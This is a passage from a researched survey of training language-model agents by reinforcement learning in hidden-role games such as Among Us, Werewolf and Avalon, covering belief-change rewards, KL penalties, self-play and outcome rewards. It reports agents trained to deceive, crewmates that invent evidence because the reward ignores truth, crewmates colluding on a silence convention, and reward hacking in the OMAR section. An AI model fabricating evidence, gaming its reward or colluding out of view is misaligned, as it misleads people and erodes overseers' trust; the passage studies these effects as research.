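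*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already rewarded agents for having a causal effect on what others did. Each agent estimated this effect by simulating other actions it could have taken. That method rewarded influence in any direction, whereas the Among Us experiment rewards a crewmate's influence only when it shifts listeners' beliefs towards the true imposter.

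Sarkar and colleagues reverse the sign of this reward when they train the imposter, so Green's accusation of Pink earns Green +0.20. The imposter also receives the ordinary reward for winning, which likewise depends on keeping the crewmates from voting it out.

### An invented sighting earns as much as a real one

The reward does not depend on whether the message is true. If Blue made up the sighting of Green near the body, and Pink and Yellow reacted the same way, Blue would still receive +0.55. If Blue truthfully said that Pink was in the room with the body, and Yellow started to suspect Pink instead of Green, the sum would fall and Blue would lose reward.

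Blue has to be right about the culprit, since it loses reward if it persuades the others to suspect an innocent player. The belief-change reward therefore favours accurate accusations, regardless of how the speaker supports them.

The listening loss doesn't discourage this kind of lie either. When a crewmate invents evidence against the real imposter, listeners who believe the story move closer to the right answer, so their loss falls. The loss gives them a reason to distrust an invented story only when it points to the wrong player. This may help explain why the trained crewmates sometimes made up evidence.

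Sarkar and colleagues also found that a bare accusation, which only names a player, generally made the others more likely to vote against that player. Newer and larger models react similarly. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters on 1,224 messages from Werewolf games. The models rated how far each message changed their view of the accused player, on a scale from −3 (towards the village) to +3 (towards the Werewolves). Direct accusations shifted the rating by an average of +0.98 when villagers made them and +0.74 when Werewolves did. When listeners react this way, a crewmate can earn much of its reward just by naming the right player.

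In a later paper, *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) also reward messages that make teammates more certain of the right answer, but only if the statement is correct and the speaker had grounds for it. Their players discuss entries in a table of ratings, so a program can check each statement against the table.

### The KL penalty and the world-modeling loss

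The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which the paper prints with the wrong sign. In the notation used above, the equation for reinforcement learning reads

*L* = −E Σ [γ*ᵗr* + λ ln(π/π₀)]

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the action it took, π₀ is the original RWKV's probability for the same action, and λ is the weight of the KL term. Because of the minus sign in front, lowering *L* means raising everything inside the brackets. As printed, the formula would thus give the model a bonus for moving away from natural language. The text describes a constraint that does the reverse, so the intended expression inside the brackets is

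γ*ᵗr* − λ ln(π/π₀)

Sarkar and colleagues cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) for this term, and that paper subtracts it in this way. The training results also make sense only if the term is a penalty, because speech degenerated when its weight was too low.

The weight in the experiments was 0.05. If training doubles the probability of a token, the reward falls by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Doubling the probability of every token in a 20-token message would reduce the reward by about 0.69, which is substantial when a win earns 1.

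A further term, the *world-modeling loss*, trains the model to predict the next observation that the game will send it:

*L* = −ln π(next observation | history and chosen action)

This loss trains the recurrent model to keep in its limited memory whatever helps it predict what comes next, including where it last saw the other players. It also keeps training the model on complete sentences. Without the loss, reinforcement learning made the action tokens more probable everywhere, and the models began to output them in the middle of discussions, where tokens for moves such as "go north" meant nothing. Predicting observations also led crewmates to phrase their messages like the game's own reports, which probably made the messages easier for other players to understand.

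### Most of the improvement came from the listening loss

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Sarkar and colleagues compared crewmates trained with different combinations of losses, repeating the training with three random seeds. In these tests, the imposter and one crewmate were always the model trained on the listening loss alone. That model had learned to predict who the imposter was but not which moves win the game, so as the imposter it was not a strong opponent.

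Even so, untrained crewmates won less than 20% of games, and the model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better than the one with 1.5 billion. Plain reinforcement learning raised the win rate well above both. But the trained crewmates were still poor at identifying the imposter, so much of their improvement probably came from better moves, such as finishing tasks.

The researchers also started reinforcement learning from the model that had already learned to identify imposters. It quickly lost the skill and went back to voting for every player with equal probability. Training therefore has to include the listening loss while the model learns to play, not only at the start.

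When it did, win rates rose sharply. Adding the belief-change reward raised them further, but by a relatively small amount. The complete method won twice as often as plain reinforcement learning ("nearly" twice, according to the researchers' poster) and more than three times as often as the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

The small gain from the belief-change reward is hard to interpret. For stability, Sarkar and colleagues gave the listening loss a weight of 3.0 in the complete method but only 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward, so some of the gain may come from the larger listening weight. On the other hand, the new reward had less to improve because the crewmates, which started out as language models, already often shared their suspicions without any reward for speaking.

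Crewmates trained with the complete method often accused the imposter by name and gave supporting details, whereas the original RWKV tended to invent a wider story and play a character in it. Many sample conversations are still clumsy. In one, a crewmate reports that a player who is present and talking is dead, and in another, two crewmates claim to be the player they are accusing. The crewmates win the first of these games anyway, which suggests that listeners were responding mainly to the names in the messages.

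### Imposters that adapt

Crewmates trained against a fixed imposter may learn a trick that only works against that imposter. To test for this, Sarkar and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play, each time training a new imposter against the current crewmates and then new crewmates against that imposter. At each stage they measured how far a newly trained imposter could lower the crewmates' win rate, and how far newly trained crewmates could raise it again. A large gap between the two win rates would mean that each side was exploiting weaknesses that its opponent could soon learn to avoid.

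The gap narrowed within a few rounds, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the seed. Crewmates from the first round, which had played only against the unskilled imposter, already held up fairly well against one trained specifically to beat them. The adapted imposters learned to accuse other players as a crewmate would, and this sometimes worked.

This is reasonable evidence against a simple trick. Random votes after the first kill would find the imposter in only about a quarter of games, though tasks and abstentions make that a rough comparison. But the imposters were also small RWKV models trained with the same kind of reward. The result shows that this training method could not produce an imposter that reliably beat these crewmates, but a more capable liar might.

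### Other maps and team sizes

During training, every game had four crewmates and one imposter, each crewmate had three to five tasks, and the map was a 1 × 3, 2 × 2 or 2 × 3 grid. The tests added 2 × 1 and 3 × 2 maps, games with two or six tasks per crewmate, and games with three or five crewmates.

The methods ranked in roughly the same order across the game settings. The shape of the map made little difference, although small maps were somewhat easier for the crewmates because the imposter had fewer chances to kill without a witness. Adding tasks lowered the crewmates' win rate because they took longer to win by finishing them, while adding crewmates raised it.

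That last result is weaker evidence of generalization than it might appear. With a fifth crewmate, the crew can make one wrong ejection and still win, which alone raises its win rate from 25% to 47% if it votes at random after every kill. A crew could therefore do much better in the larger game without being any better at deduction. The tests do show that the trained skills survived modest changes in the settings, but the rules, the type of evidence and the model in the frozen seat all stayed the same.

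### Speech that turns into random tokens

The models that drifted into random tokens when the KL weight was too small also stopped improving. Tuning the weight carefully fixed this.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why outcome rewards allow such drift. They study models that reason in writing before answering and are rewarded only for correct answers. They prove that this training lets the wording of the reasoning move any distance from human language, while supervised fine-tuning keeps the drift within a fixed limit. They also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward the model can reach. This suggests a tradeoff in weighting a KL penalty, because too little weight lets speech decay and too much holds back useful learning.

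The parallel with Among Us is only partial. Sullivan and Koller study unusual language that still works for the model, and they exclude cases in which a model repeats meaningless text to exploit a reward. The random tokens in Among Us didn't help anyone win. Sullivan and Koller's proofs also concern a model writing for itself, whereas a crewmate's words have to influence listeners.

### Crewmates that agree to stay silent

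A worse problem arose when all four crewmates trained at the same time, because the odd behaviour then did win games. The crewmates sometimes learned to output a blank line when it was their turn to speak. The imposter had not learned to do this and kept talking, so everybody voted for the only player who had spoken. In other runs, the crewmates learned to wait in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or be able to vote out whoever left.

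These private conventions led to nearly perfect win rates in the first round of self-play, but they fail as soon as the imposter learns to behave the same way. They exploit an opponent that has already committed to a strategy, like the secret password in the theory of hidden-role games.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose the original model would output a blank line 5% of the time and training raises this to 95%. The penalty for each silent turn is then 0.05 × ln 19, or about 0.15. For two silent turns it is about 0.29, while turning a loss into a win raises the reward by 2. A blank line is normal text, so the penalty is too small to outweigh a trick that nearly always wins.

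Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by always using a frozen copy of the listening-only model for one crewmate. This crewmate kept talking whatever the others learned. If the trained crewmates stay silent, there are now usually two speakers, the frozen crewmate and the imposter, so voting for one of them at random ejects an innocent player half the time. The convention could still work if the imposter kills the frozen crewmate first, but self-play helps there because an imposter can also learn to keep quiet.

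The frozen seat follows the approach of *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), in which a learning algorithm controls some members of a team and has to cooperate with others that it doesn't control. The number of outside teammates varies in that paper's setting, and their behaviour may be unfamiliar. The Among Us crew had exactly one outside teammate, which was the same model in every game, so the trained crewmates could still have adapted to its habits.

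Self-play often produces private conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents trained with themselves developed specialized codes that new partners didn't understand. Their remedy uses symmetries in the game, such as interchangeable card colours, to keep agents from relying on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. This method would not have prevented the silence convention, because speaking and staying silent aren't interchangeable.

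Models that have never trained together can also run into this problem. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested recent models on a small cooperative game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If the two agree on what the light means, they score 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob can only guess from the light and they average 0, so Alice should show him the animal for a certain score of 5.

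Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", which worked well when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2 read the light as "dog". In one game between the two, Gemini wrote that the choice was arbitrary but signalled anyway, and GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning "natural". Pairs of different models scored well below 5. Some smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, chose the safe option. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 had paid to show the animal in about 75% of games, but after being told this it did so in about 5% and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

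## Training on wins and losses alone

A reward for winning requires only the game's result. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what good play looks like, or run a program that polls the listeners after every message, as a belief-change reward requires. In Among Us, though, crewmates trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won more often but remained poor at identifying the imposter.

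Two studies from late 2026 trained models on wins and losses in several games. Zhang and colleagues found that this training doesn't reliably teach a model to play, but He and colleagues found that it helped a model that had first been trained to imitate stronger players. Imitation raised the model's win rate from 33% to 57%, and training on wins and losses then raised it to 81%.

### One learning player in six games

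Zhang and colleagues chose six games in which players reveal hidden information in different ways. In Werewolf and One Night Werewolf, they reveal it through accusations and votes. Avalon and Secret Hitler add formal procedures, such as team proposals and elections. In Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, players compare answers and clues to find who is uninformed or guilty.

In each game, the learning model controls one player and fixed pretrained models control the others. The learning player's role changes from game to game, so the model has to learn both sides. A win earns 1 and a loss 0, so the mean reward is the share of games won. These are the figures that Zhang and colleagues report:

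| Game | Start | Peak | Average | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | | 0.88 | | 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | close to the end value | | 0.52 | |
| Avalon | 0.23 | | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Secret Hitler | | | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Spyfall | | | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Deception | | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In Avalon, the learning player improved by 16 points between the start and end of the run, but its average of 0.25 means that for most of the run it won about as often as it had at the start. Zhang and colleagues see the clearest positive signal in Secret Hitler, but the final reward there is almost the same as the average, so the learning player may have won often from the beginning rather than improved.

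The peaks and end points are also weak evidence because they may rest on very few games. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many games each point represents. Outside Avalon, every peak and end value in the table is a multiple of 1/8 rounded to two decimals, which is what eight games per point would produce. A player with a constant 50% chance of winning each game has a 3.5% chance (9/256) of winning at least seven of eight. Over 100 training steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 97%.

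If the points do represent so few games, Werewolf's rise to 0.88 and fall to 0.38 could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the model found useful ways of accusing and voting but still didn't play consistently well. Either way, the curves show no lasting improvement in most of the games.

### Why the Assassin learned

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the Avalon experiment with the learning player in the same role throughout. The reward still depended only on winning. The Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while the results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion remained noisy.

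The Assassin's reward depends heavily on one decision. Suppose the good side completes three missions in 80% of games. An Assassin who then picks one of the three good players at random finds Merlin a third of the time, so evil wins

0.20 + 0.80 × 1/3 = 47%

of all games. An Assassin who finds Merlin half the time wins 60%. Better judgement in this one decision therefore raises the win rate by 13 points, whereas a single good accusation in a long discussion might raise it by only one or two.

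GRPO gives every turn in a game the same credit, so it doesn't single out the final guess. But once the good side has completed its missions, a correct guess always wins and a wrong one always loses. Over many games, the credit for correct guesses adds up, while the credit for unimportant remarks largely cancels out.

The Assassin's replies also became much shorter. During missions and votes, it often just agreed briefly and left its real decision for the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it learned to concentrate on identifying Merlin. This is plausible, but for this experiment they report only the reward and reply length, not how often the Assassin named Merlin correctly. Some of the improvement could have come from the missions, for example because shorter replies gave the good side less information.

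### From 33% to 81%

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider together. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate winning turns, then trained it on game outcomes. Each update in this second stage used 36 deals, 12 from each game, with eight replays of each deal. The learning model took one seat, frozen copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the opposing side. A KL penalty kept the learning model close to the fine-tuned version rather than to the original Qwen.

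The main run had 180 updates and therefore used 51,840 games. To measure progress, He and colleagues let the model play all the seats on one side against Gemma. Each test consists of 360 games, 60 for each side of each game. They used the same recipe for a smaller and a larger model:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 80.8% |
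| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 61.4% | 82.2% |

Imitation and outcome training each added about 24 points to the 4B model's win rate. A strategy guide that GPT-5 wrote after studying the untrained model's games raised that model's win rate only to 42%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, two of the models that Qwen had imitated, won 64% and 58% of the same kinds of games against Gemma.

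With 360 games, the standard error of these win rates is between 2 and 3 points, so chance can't explain the gains. The recipe also worked when repeated, with a second run of the 4B model reaching 81.4%. He and colleagues then trained the 4B model ten more times with a lighter recipe that used half as many games per update. All ten runs beat the fine-tuned model at every checkpoint. After 240 updates, their win rates ranged from 72.5% to 79.2% and averaged 75.0%.

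The three model sizes started 13 points apart and finished within 2 points of each other. Part of the smaller models' improvement may have come from losing bad habits. In the earlier *SOCIALGYM* tournament, untrained Qwen3-1.7B villagers cast only 16% of their votes for a Werewolf, whereas random voting would have done so 43% of the time. The similar final results may also mean that all three models learned how to beat Gemma in these particular games, since each improved much less on games outside the training set.

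In Werewolf, the village side's improvement is easy to connect to the result of the game. There are six players, so after the first kill, two Werewolves face three others. If the village then eliminates the wrong player, the sides are equal and the Werewolves win immediately, unless the Witch has saved the first victim or poisoned a Werewolf. After imitation, all the villagers voted together for a Werewolf on the first day in 15 of 60 games and won 9 of those. After outcome training, they did so in 37 of 60 games and won 36. Rewarding wins could teach this habit because a single vote so often decided the game.

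### Why the two studies disagree

Every outcome-training run that started from He and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on the trained games, so rewards for winning can work. It is less clear why they worked so poorly for Zhang and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained, with no imitation stage described | Fine-tuned on winning turns |
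| Games | Six, with a separate reward curve for each | Three, trained together |
| Games that GRPO compares | From the same or a comparable situation | Eight replays of one deal |
| Other players | Fixed pretrained models | Fine-tuned teammates and Gemma-3-27B opponents |
| Length of training | Not stated | 180 updates in the main run |
| What the results measure | One trained player, during training | A whole trained team, in separate test games |

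**Measurement.** The last difference could make similar learning look very different. Both studies train one player at a time, but He and colleagues test with copies of the trained model in every seat on its side. Suppose one trained player raises its side's win rate by 6 percentage points. Four such players might raise it by 24, but a curve for one player would show only the 6-point rise. If each value on that curve came from eight games, its standard error would be about 18 percentage points, so the rise would be very hard to see. Testing He and colleagues' trained model alone among untrained teammates would help check this explanation, but neither study reports that result.

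**Imitation.** Neither study tested the effect of starting with imitation, because He and colleagues never applied outcome training to the untrained model. One possible advantage is that a better player wins often enough to learn from its successes. This probably matters less than it seems. If a model has a 23% chance of winning every game, as at the start of the Avalon run, a group of eight games contains both wins and losses

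1 − 0.77⁸ − 0.23⁸ = 88%

of the time. Deals that vary in difficulty would lower this figure, but the model would still have many groups to learn from.

Imitation may have helped more by improving the conversation. It cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and the frozen teammates had the same training, which made them more likely to respond sensibly to a good argument. Zhang and colleagues' later experiments suggest that a model can also improve without imitation. When they trained a whole side of six-player Werewolf with rewards for identifying roles and influencing votes, its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. But they changed both the reward and the number of learning players, so the result is weak evidence about outcome rewards alone.

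He and colleagues always compare a game with replays of the same deal, and did not test alternatives. Zhang and colleagues say their groups come from the "same or comparable" game condition. If the learning player's role can vary within a group, luck affects the comparison.

Suppose the model plays a group of eight games, four as a Werewolf and four as a Villager, and the Werewolves usually win three games out of four. A typical group then contains three wins as a Werewolf and one as a Villager. Each win gets an advantage of +1 and each loss −1, so the average is +0.5 for the Werewolf games and −0.5 for the Villager games, even if the model played both roles equally well. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they add noise and slow learning.

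Zhang and colleagues tested whether learning several roles at once was the problem in Avalon. Keeping the role fixed produced clear improvement only for the Assassin. The model trained by He and colleagues also had to learn both sides, and it won more often on each against Gemma. Mixed roles therefore explain little of the disagreement, although they may make some games harder to learn.

**Opponents.** In a test by He and colleagues, a model that had trained only against itself won 69% of its games against Gemma after 40 updates, so the early improvement didn't depend on practising against Gemma. They didn't test the model with untrained teammates of the kind Zhang and colleagues used.

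The model trained by He and colleagues improved gradually across several measurements, taking 40 updates, or 11,520 games, to rise from 57% to 68%. At eight games per step, that many games would take 1,440 steps. Zhang and colleagues may have stopped training long before their model could improve by a comparable amount, but they give too little information to check.

The choice of games can't account for the whole disagreement, because both studies trained on Werewolf. Short games with a decisive vote may suit outcome rewards, as the first-day votes in He and colleagues' version suggest. But One Night Werewolf also has a single decisive vote, and Zhang and colleagues' model didn't improve at it. Training on three games together might also have helped He and colleagues' model, but they didn't train on each game separately for comparison.

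The imitation stage, the amount of training, the repeated deals and the way of measuring progress are therefore the most likely explanations, but nobody has tested them separately. A direct test would run He and colleagues' recipe from the untrained Qwen3-4B and change nothing else.

### Training one seat, a team or both sides

He and colleagues also varied how many players the learning model controls. They started each time from the same fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and measured the win rate against Gemma on the three trained games:

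| The learning model controls | Early result | Result after 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One seat | 68.1% after 40 updates | 81.1% |
| Its whole team | 67.5% after 60 updates | 80.3% |
| Both teams (self-play) | 68.6% after 40 updates | Collapsed near update 90 |

On these games, controlling a whole team worked as well as controlling one seat. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Single-seat training did better only on games outside the training set.

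Whole-team training wasn't faster, even though it updates the model on the turns of up to four players instead of one. Those turns all share the same result, so if the village wins, all four of its players receive credit, and the extra turns don't help identify whose speech made the difference.

Self-play began just as well but then collapsed, with the model's answers growing until they reached the maximum length. It collapsed the same way when He and colleagues restarted the run. The main single-seat run, its repetition and the ten lighter runs all finished without collapsing.

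He and colleagues don't establish the cause. Self-play may not directly reward sensible speech, because when the same model plays both sides, one side usually wins even if everybody writes nonsense. A team that writes nonsense against Gemma should lose more often and so be penalized for it. The KL penalty and the penalty for unreadable answers should discourage nonsense in either case, but they weren't enough to keep the self-play run stable.

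Self-play can also stall while the model's text still looks normal. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two-player conversation and bargaining games. The models settled into a narrow way of playing, so nearly every game ended the same way. The expected reward then matched the actual reward, so the advantages shrank to almost zero and learning stopped.

They measure the variety of results with

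*H* = −(1/ln 3) Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum covers the shares *p* of wins, draws and losses. *H* is 1 when all three results are equally common. If 98% of games are draws and wins and losses make up 1% each, it falls to about 0.10.

*H* can be low even when training hasn't stalled, because the results may be changing quickly. Wang and colleagues therefore also keep two running averages of the reward, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. When the averages agree and *H* is low, the program changes the expected reward. It compares the most common result with the highest value the fast average has reached, and the rarer results with the lowest.

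Suppose nearly all games are draws, which earn 0, and the fast average has ranged from −0.3 to +0.3. With the correction at full strength, a draw gets an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and a rare win gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A rare loss gets −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 instead of −1. Penalizing draws and reducing the penalty for losses encourages the model to try other strategies.

In a negotiation game, Qwen3-4B trained with this method won an average of 32% of games against three commercial models, compared with 21% for the best earlier method. The correction might not have fixed He and colleagues' self-play run, because they describe runaway text rather than predictable results, and encouraging unusual results wouldn't necessarily keep the language under control.

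Training against fixed opponents also has a weakness, because a model can learn to exploit their particular habits. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MARSHAL*, trained models by self-play in two-player games without hidden teams. These models did much better on games outside their training than models trained against fixed expert opponents. He and colleagues found the reverse, but they trained on three games at once and used games with four to six players, so the two comparisons don't show that one method is better everywhere.

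### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, managed to train a model by self-play in Werewolf, with additional safeguards. In their method, OMAR, one model writes every player's speeches. The players all speak at the same time and see each other's speeches only in the next turn. This simplifies training but changes the game. If Ruth announces that Tom is a Werewolf, he can't respond until the next turn.

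OMAR also assigns credit differently, returning to PPO and its value function instead of using GRPO. GRPO compares independent attempts at the same task, but the players in one conversation determine the result together. Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing the players' rewards would therefore make little sense. In self-play, He and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing replays of the whole game.

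Ordinary PPO treats all of a player's turns as one long text and passes the final reward back through every token. Its estimates become less reliable as the conversation grows, so OMAR splits the calculation into two stages.

The *turn-level* stage treats each speech as a single step. Let *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃ be the value function's predictions at the end of a player's three turns, and let *R* be the final reward. In simplified form, with a decay factor of 0.9 per turn, the advantages are

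*A*₃ = *R* − *V*₃

*A*₂ = *V*₃ − *V*₂ + 0.9 *A*₃

*A*₁ = *V*₂ − *V*₁ + 0.9 *A*₂

The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Turn | Predicted reward | Advantage if the player wins (*R* = 1) | Advantage if the player loses (*R* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.41 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | +0.57 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |

The prediction rises after the second turn, so that turn gets the most credit for a win and the least blame for a loss. GRPO would have given all three turns the same advantage. The *token-level* stage then treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and uses PPO's usual calculation to divide it among the tokens. A token's credit depends on its own turn's advantage, so the calculation doesn't have to pass the final reward back through the whole conversation token by token.

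This works only if the value function makes good predictions. If its estimate of the village's chances wrongly rises after a persuasive lie, the wrong turn gets credit. Jiang and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary PPO in Werewolf, so the contribution of the two-stage calculation there is unknown.

The Werewolf training run used Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side. Players who left the game early received 75% of their reward, which gave them a reason to protect themselves at their team's expense. Suppose Ruth's team has a 60% chance of winning if she stays in the game and a 75% chance if she lets the others eliminate her. Sacrificing herself would help her team but lower her expected reward from 0.60 to about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75).

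With the trained model, the Werewolf side's win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. If each figure comes from 100 games, the number Jiang and colleagues used in their other evaluation, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. They don't report a corresponding result for the village, so the experiment shows improvement only for the Werewolves.

They also compared players who survived to the end with players who were eliminated earlier. Surviving Werewolves hid their identity convincingly in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated Werewolves, and were more likely to steer votes towards villagers (43% compared with 26%). Surviving villagers recognized deception more often than eliminated ones (51% compared with 34%). These figures compare trained players with each other, not with the model before training, so they show which behaviours go along with survival but not whether training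 made them more common. Survivors may also have had more chances to display these behaviours.

The reward for winning is only one part of OMAR's training. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates human experts' Werewolf games. During training, GPT-5 checks whether each speech sounds natural, contains some reasoning and follows the required format. It also looks for signs that the model's output is degrading, such as repeated instructions or mixed languages. If a speech fails the check, the program sets its turn-level reward to zero, so it earns no credit from a win. Jiang and colleagues also stop a run when too many speeches fail.

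They report that training without these measures "fails easily" and produces little of value. They blame *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When only the final result counts, a poor speech can earn credit because the speaker's team won. Games like Werewolf make the problem worse, because one team always wins, however badly everyone plays. They describe the measures together, so it is unclear whether the imitation stage, the filter or early stopping matters most. The filter also relies on a language-model judge, which games with clear winners were supposed to make unnecessary. The single-seat runs by He and colleagues remained stable without such a judge.

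## Learning strategy and speech in Werewolf: separately or together

A Werewolf player has to decide what to do, such as whether to reveal a role, and then find words that make the plan work. When one model does both, it has to learn both skills at once from a reward for winning. Several earlier systems instead used reinforcement learning or a game-solving algorithm to choose the strategy, and a language model to write the speeches.

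This division had precedents in games whose moves are easy to list. DeepRole, the Avalon program that played without conversation, combined counterfactual regret minimization with value networks that learned from self-play. Meta's Cicero (2022) played at a human level in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. Jin and colleagues describe Cicero as having one module that learned to plan through reinforcement learning and another that wrote messages to serve the plan.

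Discussion in Werewolf has no list of legal moves for a planner to choose from, so researchers who wanted to separate strategy from speech had to reduce free conversation to a short list of options.

### Picking one of three proposed actions

Xu and colleagues let a language model write the options during the game. They wanted to correct the bias they had seen in rock-paper-scissors, where GPT-4 favoured Rock despite reasoning correctly. The same problem appeared in Werewolf, where the Werewolves should pick a victim at random on the first night because they know nothing about the other players' roles. An agent that relied on the language model alone clearly favoured killing Player 0, and a Doctor who noticed this could protect that player.

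Their agent first has GPT-3.5-turbo guess each player's role and rate each player's reliability from 1 to 10. The model labels statements from players rated above 6 as possible truths and the rest as possible deceptions. It then proposes three different actions. In one example, a Werewolf's options were to claim to be the Seer and accuse Player 1, to cast suspicion on Player 2 or 3, or to say little and watch.

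A small separate network chooses among the three. It receives the situation and the options as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and gives each option a probability. Training changes only this network, using a reward of +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, plus small bonuses such as +1 for voting for a Werewolf.

Training removed the bias on the first night, and the Werewolves chose their victims almost evenly. The Doctor's choice also improved. If the Werewolves pick one of the five non-Werewolves at random, a Doctor who protects himself blocks the kill 1/5 of the time, or 20%. Protecting one of the six other players at random works only 4/5 × 1/6 of the time, or 13%, because the Doctor doesn't know which of them are Werewolves. The language model alone protected someone else in 38% of cases, while the trained agent protected itself in 94%.

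Villagers with the trained network also abstained much less often when two players claimed to be the Seer, as Ruth and Tom do. Without it, villagers abstained 69% of the time. If Ines, Paul and Kate all abstain, Tom and Max outvote Ruth by two to one and eliminate the real Seer.

To see which parts of the agent mattered, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time and played each reduced version against the full agent:

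| Version | Wins as villagers | Wins as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Network chooses votes and night moves, but not speeches | 28% | 66% |
| Language model chooses among the three options | 23% | 61% |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |
| Single action, without the role-guessing step | 16% | 54% |

The two figures in the first row come from the same games, in which the full agent plays itself, so they must add up to 100%. The other rows show how much worse each version does in the same seats.

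Proposing three options barely helped when the language model chose among them, because its choices were still biased. Having the trained network choose instead added 7 points for villagers and 9 for Werewolves. Most of the villagers' gain came from votes and night moves. Letting the network choose speeches as well added only 2 points for villagers and 4 for Werewolves. Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing speeches helps Werewolves more because they need a convincing lie, whereas villagers can simply be honest. That is plausible, but if each figure comes from 100 games, as in their main tournament, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

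Speech matters even though choosing speeches brought only a small gain. When the villagers said nothing, their win rate fell from 30% to 6%, close to the 8% that random voting achieves in a seven-player game without special roles. The language model's own speeches already provided most of that benefit, which left the network less to add.

**Varied opponents.** The network did not train only against itself. In each training game, it controlled four players, while the other three used policies drawn from a pool. The pool contained earlier versions of the network and six language-model players with fixed styles, such as a Werewolf who quietly follows the others or one who accuses aggressively. Xu and colleagues compared this with plain self-play:

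| Training | Wins as villagers | Wins as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Varied pool | 30% | 70% |
| Self-play | 26% | 66% |

Training against varied opponents should make an agent harder to surprise, and both differences are in that direction. But each is only about one standard error, even using the fairly small standard errors that Xu and colleagues report. The test opponent was also the pool-trained agent itself, which had trained with its own earlier versions among other partners, while the self-play agent had never played against it.

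Because the separate network works on embeddings of ordinary text, researchers can attach it to another language model without retraining it. But it can't improve the options it chooses from. If all three of Tom's proposed speeches are poor, the network can only select the least bad one.

### Choosing a discussion tactic

Jin and colleagues wrote the list of options by hand. In their One Night Werewolf agent, the learned policy chooses what kind of thing to say, and a language model then writes the speech. The policy has six tactics to choose from:

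| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Report what the player saw or did | Invent or change it |
| Accusation | Accuse someone in line with the player's own beliefs | Accuse someone against those beliefs |
| Defence | Defend a player sincerely | Defend a player with a false account |

"Honest" here means consistent with what the speaker knows or believes, so a Seer's outdated report still counts as honest evidence.

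Playing new games with language models was too slow for ordinary reinforcement learning, so Jin and colleagues trained the policy on records of games between GPT-4 players. The policy learns a score *Q*(*s*, *z*), which predicts the final result if a player uses tactic *z* in situation *s*. Fixed records create a danger, because the policy may give a high score to a tactic that the recorded players hardly ever tried, and no new game will correct the mistake. *Conservative Q-learning*, the method they used, therefore adds a penalty:

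ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *z*) − *Q*(*s*, *z*₀)

The sum covers all six tactics, and *z*₀ is the one the recorded player used. Suppose *z*₀ scores 0.5, an untried tactic scores 2, and the other four score 0. The penalty is then 2.07. Lowering the untried tactic's score to 0 reduces the penalty to 1.39, so training lowers scores that the records don't support.

In a five-player test, an agent based on Google's Gemini took one seat, and its role changed from game to game. The other four players did not use a list of tactics.

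| How the agent chose its tactic | Wins when the others used Gemini | Wins when the others used GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| The language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| The trained policy chose | 70% | 50% |

Choosing tactics at random worked no better than having none, so the benefit came from choosing a suitable tactic, not just from having a list. It is less certain how much reinforcement learning helped. Jin and colleagues ran 30 games for each evaluation, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 9 points. The trained policy's lead over random choice is clear in the Gemini games, but its leads of 8 and 13 points over the language model's own choice could be due to chance.

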